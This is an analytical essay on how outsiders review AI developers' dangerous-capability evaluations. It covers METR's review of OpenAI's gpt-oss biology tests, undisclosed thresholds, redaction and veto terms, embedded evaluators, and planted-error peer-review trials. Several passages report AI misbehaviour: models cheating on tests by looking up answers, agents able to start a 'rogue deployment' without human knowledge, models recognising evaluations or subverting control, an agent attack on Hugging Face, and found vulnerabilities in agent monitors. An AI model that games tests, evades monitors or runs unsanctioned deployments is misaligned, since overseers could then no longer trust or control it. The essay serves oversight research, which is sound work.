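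Readers can settle some of these differences themselves. METR credited OpenAI with adding plots for one test, while OpenAI wrote that it had added them for both biology and hacking. The paper by Wallace and colleagues contains plots for both. Readers can't check the dispute about criteria, because OpenAI has not published them.

By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations but three of the other eleven. It implemented five of the seven on elicitation but two of the six that proposed further tests. New tests usually take longer to build than changes to a training run, which may partly explain the difference, although every recommendation was supposed to fit the 14-day limit.

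OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations, none of which is on METR's list of six. The first was to let the model make several attempts at every task and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little gain from doing it everywhere. The second was to measure how much refusals lower closed models' scores. OpenAI said these models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks that most of its tests use. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI said that no other test gave the same signal, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. The card gives no reasons for the other eight recommendations that OpenAI did not act on.

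### The error in ProtocolQA

The research organization FutureHouse built ProtocolQA from published laboratory procedures. For each question, it added a serious mistake to a procedure and described the failed result, and the test-taker has to work out how to fix it. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions, which are harder and closer to real work.

METR focused on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier model, o3, had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the case for gpt-oss depended partly on a comparison with o3. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of their four main biology tests and below it on the rest. That result is reassuring only if o3 really was below High, and a fault in ProtocolQA could have undermined that judgement.

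METR had asked for robustness checks, and it reports that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance, but it does not give the size or cause of the error. The cause may have been web access, since a model with a browser could look up the original procedure and compare it with the altered one. OpenAI reran o3 with a list of blocked websites, which fits this explanation, and Wallace and colleagues describe blocking sites to stop models from cheating. Anthropic's BrowseComp scores had a similar problem.

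The error made models look more dangerous than they were. Suppose experts score 54%, and a model scores 57% on the faulty version and 49% on the corrected one. On the faulty version, the model beats the last expert baseline, and the company may have to treat it as High even though it cannot do the work. So the correction helped OpenAI's case for release. Readers should want the scores before and after such a correction, as they would if it had hurt the company's case.

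OpenAI also built a second test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used in the laboratory and that are not available online, which makes it harder for a model to look up the answers. Every model scored below the threshold of 36.4%, so the conclusion no longer depended on ProtocolQA alone. But the threshold was the 80th-percentile score among only 12 experts, so a couple of different recruits could have moved it noticeably. Both tests were still in use in 2026, when OpenAI listed them in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant.

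At least one ambiguity remained after the review. In the model card, OpenAI calls 54% the "consensus" expert score on ProtocolQA and gives the median as 42%. Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the score of the 80th-percentile expert. Both could be true by coincidence, but one label is probably wrong. This does not affect the conclusion, because every model scored below both figures, but it is awkward because clearer expert baselines were among the improvements OpenAI listed.

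### The missing thresholds

METR asked OpenAI what result would have led it to classify the model as High, such as which expert baselines the model would have had to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means recording it before running the test. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure it had used to register them.

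The two answers are compatible. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI bases its decision on test results and other evidence, including how sound the tests were. ProtocolQA is a good argument for allowing judgement, because a rigid rule might have forced a company to act on the faulty scores. Judgement can also lead to a more cautious conclusion. In 2026 OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the level above High.

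But outsiders can't tell whether a company weighed the evidence fairly or chose the convenient interpretation. On another of the biology tests, which covers practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus answers, which scored 80%. A company that picks its baseline after seeing these results can accurately report either that its model is better than most experts or that it is worse than the experts' consensus. A private threshold set beforehand would prevent this, but readers would have to take the company's word that it existed.

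OpenAI had asked METR to judge only whether the justification for the thresholds was clear, not whether the thresholds were right. METR would prefer that developers publish thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next, but it acknowledges that this is difficult when there are new tests, such as TroubleshootingBench in this case. As a compromise, it suggests that developers share updated thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before each evaluation.

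### Reviewing a method or running new tests

OpenAI chose a methodology review because few outsiders could have repeated its training, and if a weaker attempt had failed to make the model dangerous, the reason might have been the outsiders' equipment. The review took several weeks of reading, questioning and writing, but the reviewers didn't have to buy millions of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI hopes to use the same approach where outsiders can't practically run a test, or where no outside test exists yet.

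These are good reasons, but the choice meant that OpenAI did the training and most of the measurements. A methodology reviewer can notice thin training data, an unstated assumption or a doubtful test, but would probably miss a miscopied score or an unreported run. Independent evaluators can catch some of these problems and may also discover an ability the developer did not think to measure.

SecureBio reviewed the gpt-oss study and also tested the fine-tuned model itself. Such evaluations can date quickly. SecureBio compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, the most capable open-weight model it could get at the time, but two strong competitors, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out before OpenAI published. OpenAI compared the model with those two internally.

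OpenAI's two summaries of SecureBio's results also differ. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that the fine-tuned model remained below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Wallace and colleagues wrote that it performed similarly to o3 on average. The card also covers manual testing, so the summaries may describe different sets of tasks. The difference matters because the case for release rested partly on the model being weaker than o3.

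Independent evaluation is more practical when outsiders only have to question a model rather than retrain it. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio ran biology tests on an OpenAI model before its general release, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. SecureBio found the model highly capable on all the tests.

### What a report has to state

METR and the other reviewers had transcripts and could ask questions. Most outsiders have only the report, so they can review its methods only if it describes them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what such a description should contain for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Their standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

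- **Threat:** who might misuse the model and how, what the test measures, which scores would be evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and an example question.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what marked the answers, and how well the graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were on, and what the testers did to get its best performance.
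- **Performance:** average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did, who they were and how much time they had, or a reason for leaving them out.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how much time staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements.

A report earns one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none for the rest. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert baseline that readers would have to find in someone else's paper. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

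The format of a test can change what a result appears to mean. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for o3. On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

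Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the standard, which did not yet exist when the companies wrote them. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, and none met the other seven. No report included example questions, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. Gemini's report also lacked expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, though one of the expert scores came from a harder version of its test.

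The sample is small, and Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were detailed, so other companies' reports were probably worse. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. Two of them scored most of the tests independently before all three discussed the scores, and they invited the companies to object.

STREAM measures only how well a report describes a test, so a high score does not show that the test is sound. OpenAI's entry for ProtocolQA in the o3 system card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, a larger share than the entry for any test in the Claude or Gemini reports. Yet OpenAI later had to rerun o3 on ProtocolQA. Good reporting helps reviewers ask the right questions, but some errors appear only when someone checks the test itself.

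Companies may also be unwilling to publish full details. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests sharing in-depth methods only among trusted networks. Under that plan, the people best able to review a biology test would still need to be invited to see its methods in depth.

### Setting the rule before the result

Two of STREAM's criteria concern pre-registration. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability or its absence, and whether it chose them before the test. It must also state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion, and whether it had registered this publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues intend these criteria to prevent "goal-post shifting".

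In one of their invented examples, a developer tells an outside body that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because human novices score 60%. A higher score will be weak evidence of the skill and will lead to further tests. If the model then scores 64%, the developer can't raise the cut-off to 70% without someone noticing. It may still change its mind, for example because it finds a fault in the test, but it has to disclose and defend the change.

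The rule has to cover scoring as well as the cut-off. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the length of task the model could handle. According to a July 2026 eWeek story, the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR reported both, which is fair when the question is open. A developer with a danger threshold of 100 hours would have to choose between them, and could choose the convenient figure unless it had already decided how to count cheating.

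Pre-registration does not help if the threshold is too lenient or the test is bad. It would not have exposed the fault in ProtocolQA. It also fits poorly with decisions that draw on many kinds of evidence, which is how OpenAI says it makes them. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to decide this way. They suggest that developers register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and revise the set as they learn more.

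Several later proposals would start earlier or involve outsiders more closely. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, checks for a public, verifiable plan made before the test was built. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the types of harm, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before any deployment decision. It also proposes that independent evaluators judge whether a test's design can support the claim a developer wants to make, which is close to what METR did for OpenAI.

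*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) combines the two ideas for studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It recommends that government AI safety institutes keep access-controlled registers and arrange independent reviews of methods before researchers collect any data. Studies would need at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, so that a reassuring result could not simply be due to having too few participants. With such a register, OpenAI could have kept its thresholds private while an outside body confirmed what they were and when the company had set them.

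## Who controls what reviewers see and publish

OpenAI decided beforehand what the reviewers of gpt-oss could recommend, and Anthropic checks METR's reviews before METR publishes them. Developers and reviewers agree on such terms before the work begins, and readers who know them can better judge how much to trust a favorable review. The developer's rights over publication matter most. A veto allows the developer to stop a review from appearing, while a right of redaction only allows it to remove passages.

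Under earlier agreements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. METR dropped that condition for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, but it let companies leave the project without public notice. In October 2026 Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, and in November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The same month, OpenAI announced that four outside groups would work inside the company. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

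| | Misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 (older terms) | *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal report only | Each company's most capable internal models, and private information | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
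| Scope | One section of Anthropic's report | METR designed the exercise | METR chose its methods; Anthropic could refuse requests | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on any further access |
| Payment | No money; free use of models | No money; free use of models | No money; free use of models | No money; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Veto | Yes | No, but companies could leave silently | METR alone controlled its conclusions | No, but no published results on internal-only models |
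| Redaction | Any part of the review | Any private information about the company | Any private information | OpenAI can request removal of private information |
| Disclosing redactions | METR stated that there were none | METR noted only those it thought highly relevant | METR could say where they mattered | Transluce can say if they affected its conclusions |

### Companies that could leave silently

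For the *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, along with private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its private facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, concluding that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one that was hard to shut down.

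No company had the right to approve this conclusion. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes to improve accuracy or add information. But until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw for any reason without METR announcing it.

Suppose six companies join such a project and METR finds that two barely monitor their agents. If those two leave, the public report covers only the four better ones and makes the industry look better than it is. METR named the four companies that took part, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left. A silent exit is harder to detect than a veto because a report still appears.

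METR acknowledged other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some "interesting pieces of color" were removed without a note. It seldom contested a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, since a government or a large customer would want to know which of the four had the weakest monitoring. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, though it stood by its conclusions.

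Developers also redact their own reports. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and discussed the redactions in its review, so readers can learn from an outsider whether the missing text matters. Readers get less help with evidence that the developer never put in its report, because no redaction shows that it is missing. METR's May 2026 review relied partly on such evidence, and METR tried to mark where that evidence had influenced a conclusion.

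### Working inside the companies

Outside teams had tested OpenAI's models with their own methods since GPT-4. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testing a model shortly before its release is not enough, because the model may do damage inside the company months earlier or recognize that it is being tested. How dangerous it is also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning the model. Apollo's main example is an attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose too early in development for tests of the final version to catch it.

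Embedded evaluators work inside the company to get around this. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, which Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish. Readers told that "independent evaluators" have examined a Claude model therefore need to know which ones.

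Five days after this announcement, Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of Anthropic's misalignment section under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, although the reviewers called its report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment. This is good evidence about how Anthropic treats criticism, but the public never sees the reviews that a company vetoes, so published reviews will always make veto power look harmless.

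OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September 2026. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI must approve each staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

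Transluce's most restrictive term concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one but cannot publish results about it. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its overseers while a released model did not, the public would read only about the released one. The committee would know about both, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. The restriction leaves a serious gap, because internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

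Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Mowshowitz quotes the group's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

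Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo could publish this without OpenAI's confirmation if the system's logs showed it. This rule protects readers from rumors, but it also gives OpenAI a say over which testimony becomes public. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim.

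Researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow and said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. None of the groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

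The other two groups have different jobs. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and will set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it should not count as external review until Goodfire publishes criticism of OpenAI's evidence.

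### How fast is Anthropic's research?

METR had a high level of access for its study of research speed at Anthropic, but Anthropic kept a broad right to redact the findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze the data.

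*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had better access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9,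 and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Speedups like this may not increase overall progress by the same factor, because an engineer who writes code faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

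The most useful result for readers of evaluation reports came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

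Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed how close Anthropic was to its warning threshold. METR was free to publish what it noticed, but under the older terms it would have needed Anthropic's permission.

METR could also freely state its main conclusions about risk, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to those conclusions. METR couldn't clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing the redacted information, so it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

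### What readers can check

Readers can compare METR's trend with the scores of models that Anthropic and its competitors have released. They can also see how much the estimate moves when METR changes an assumption, and decide whether "about twice" is a reasonable summary. They cannot recalculate the trend for the unreleased models. They also cannot fully reconstruct why most of the team settled on a figure near two when some equally good fits gave much lower figures, because Anthropic removed some of the evidence behind that choice. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and METR itself had to rely on Anthropic for accurate and complete records.

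Summaries of a finding also tend to omit uncertainty that readers can't examine. AP (2026), summarizing the finding, said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower because it concerned well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for AI to improve at and for researchers to grade.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, particularly if, as Anthropic's leaders believe, the industry is moving too quickly. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any detailed evidence about research speed. Withholding it also suits Anthropic's commercial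 interests, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions.

Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing everything by letting a government AI safety institute read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. The STREAM standard allows this for dangerous details of biology tests. Transluce's arrangement with the OpenAI Foundation's committee is similar but weaker, because the committee is not independent of the developer.

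### The case against METR as a check

Readers have to rely on METR's independence for everything they can't check themselves. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR does not have enough independence, staff or authority to check a company of Anthropic's size. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its new terms, but most of its argument still applies.

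The first premise is that METR is too close to the people it reviews. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the remaining ones in its assessments. Its published criticism is better evidence against favoritism. For instance, it exposed a miscounted staff survey, and METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. This record rules out gross favoritism but not a milder bias. METR agreed in all five of its reviews that the risk was low, and if the risk really was low, a slightly lenient reviewer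 would have reached the same conclusion as an accurate one.

Gyges's second premise is that METR is too small. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it can grow. More importantly, reviewers can find problems without watching everything. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI. Small teams can evidently find faults, but they can't assure anyone that no others exist, so the objection is strongest when a company cites METR's presence as proof of good conduct.

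The third premise is about money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges points out are worth a lot because they are the main thing the companies sell. Evaluators have to run a model to test it, and it would be odd for METR to pay Anthropic to do that. But METR says it also uses the free tokens for research and engineering, which is a real benefit it could lose.

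Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but this rule does not exclude gifts from Anthropic's investors.

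The last premise is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and that METR's staff know it. The right to publish is some protection, because METR could tell the public if Anthropic expelled it, and that would embarrass a company that had advertised the arrangement. But expulsion would take a serious quarrel, and a reviewer is more likely to drop a small criticism to keep the access needed for a larger one. METR's account of the *Frontier Risk Report* confirms that relationships affected its decisions about which redactions to contest. This is the best evidence for Gyges's case, and it is public only because METR volunteered it.

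Gyges concludes more than the premises support. METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, and nobody should treat its agreement as certification that a model is safe. But METR has found mistakes that no outsider could have found from the public reports, and Anthropic has changed its reports in response, so METR is a meaningful check on the reports, though not on the company.

### Friendly reviewers and public evidence

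Even if METR is impartial, the next reviewer may not be. When METR's first review appeared in October 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this kind of process could give a reasonably accurate picture if companies didn't brazenly lie. He was less sure it would work once larger risks brought greater pressure. He saw the choice of a bad or biased reviewer as a particularly large threat. Greenblatt has since joined METR's technical staff.

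A company can bias a review by choosing a lenient reviewer, even if that reviewer is honest. Suppose that five competent groups would review a risk report, but they differ in how much doubt they need before they call a problem critical. If the company picks the most tolerant group, the review can be entirely sincere and will still be biased. Anthropic and OpenAI both currently choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest but don't address differences in how tolerant evaluators are.

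*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a partial remedy, which is for outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, prefers this to "verifying" and "auditing", which she argues people have begun talking about too early. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to confirm or refute cleanly, and nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk.

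Cotra expects three benefits. Competing companies would learn in detail how others handle the same safety problems, which social and legal obstacles rarely let them do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain little from haste, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

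METR's study of Anthropic came out six weeks later and fell well short of this standard. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but her first benefit depends on competitors learning from each other's evidence, and Anthropic removed evidence because competitors could learn from it. Details of how a company monitors its agents might help others with safety without speeding them up much, but details of how AI accelerates research could both help with safety and speed them up, and no rule about redaction will separate the two uses. For that kind of evidence, the public will probably get no more than a second independent reader.

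### Bank examiners and the White House Accord

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Their daily work is similar. Like METR's team, resident bank examiners work on site, read internal records, question staff and learn over months how the organization runs in practice.

The comparison with bank examiners fails on legal power. In the United States, examiners have a statutory right to a bank's records, and lying to them is a crime. The bank can't send them away, and the agencies that employ them can order it to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives. Anthropic, by contrast, can refuse METR's requests. If METR thinks a model is too dangerous to use, it can publish that opinion, but it can't stop anyone at Anthropic from using the model.

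METR also differs from bank regulators in two less obvious ways. One of the main US bank regulators is funded largely by fees from the banks it supervises, which by Gyges's reasoning should ruin its independence. The fees do less harm than that reasoning suggests because the banks must pay them. Free tokens are a smaller benefit than those fees, but Anthropic can stop providing them. The second difference favors METR, which can publish its conclusions, while bank examiners normally have to keep their findings about a bank confidential. This matters a great deal for correcting evaluation reports, since outsiders can act on a published finding even when METR can't.

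In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that does not close the gap in powers. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Anthropic says the companies pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators", wording that would cover both METR's employee-like access and Transluce's six weeks. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but considers the assessments a retreat from Altman's earlier promise.

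## Experiments with planted errors

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show which problems METR found, but not how many it missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real report's errors. Researchers who study peer review get around this by inserting errors into a finished paper, sending it to reviewers and counting how many of the inserted errors they report. Reviewers usually make other criticisms too, which are harder to score because the paper probably already had faults of its own.

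### Trials at the BMJ

The classic trials took place at the BMJ, a British medical journal. *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) reports one of them. Godlee and two colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, 221 of whom returned a report. They tested whether reviewers would find more weaknesses if they didn't know who had written the paper, or if they had to sign their reports. Neither made a difference, and the reviewers mentioned two weaknesses on average. The journal's editor added in an editorial, *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), that nobody spotted more than five and 16% spotted none.

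Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. The researchers sent them the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors added. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught a biased method of assigning participants to groups, but more than 60% of those who did not recommend rejecting the paper missed even that error.

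These averages may understate how many errors reviewers can find, because some reviewers probably stopped looking once they had found enough to recommend rejection. Stopping early makes sense when advising an editor, who needs only one or two fatal flaws to reject a manuscript, but it is a poor way to correct a report that will stay public, because every error the reviewer leaves out will continue to mislead readers.

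The same trial tested training by sending one group of reviewers to a day-long workshop after the first paper, giving another group materials to study at home, and giving a third nothing. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that on the second paper the home-study group found 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. The trained reviewers therefore found about one more of the nine errors. Six months later they were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The reviewers had expected more, with 81% of workshop participants predicting that their reviews would improve.

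Later evidence is broadly similar. Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. It also found that emailing reviewers to remind them of a reporting checklist probably does little or nothing to make the papers they review more complete.

Planted-error trials measure how many errors reviewers notice, not whether review improves what a journal publishes. For that, the editor also has to pass the criticism on and the authors have to act on it. Smith complained in 1997 that nobody had compared peer review with letting editors publish what they liked and leaving readers to point out the mistakes.

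### Language models as reviewers

AI reviewers are easier to test than people because they don't drop out and can review as many altered papers as the experimenter can pay for. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, choosing from a list of 62 types that included faulty statistics and unjustified causal claims. His first set was too easy for the models, so he made it harder by also deleting important information.

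The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the gain came from combining different systems. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, and developers have upgraded their models since, so the ranking matters less than the benefit of combining systems. Litvak also cites a University of Chicago study that planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, where the best set-up recovered 71.6% of the errors.

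All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the pre-registration details and a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Human reviewers have a similar weakness. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites a study in which reviewers of randomized trials missed more omissions than they detected.

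Seven errors missed by all eleven systems in Litvak's main results is far more than chance would produce. Each system missed between 29% and 70% of the errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing any particular one would have been 0.29 × 0.34 × … × 0.70, or less than 1 in 6,000, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The systems must therefore have shared blind spots, which is unsurprising because several were versions of the same model.

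Litvak did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers. The other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, raised trivial points or been wrong. Checking all 512 at five minutes each would take more than four hours per paper. Litvak also used a language model to match comments to errors and checked only some of the results by hand.

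Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms in *To Err Is Human*. They built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 that looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or figures that contradict the text. One copy of the model lists possible mistakes, and a second tries to remove the false ones. They ran the checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes in each. They examined 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most of the mistakes were fairly minor.

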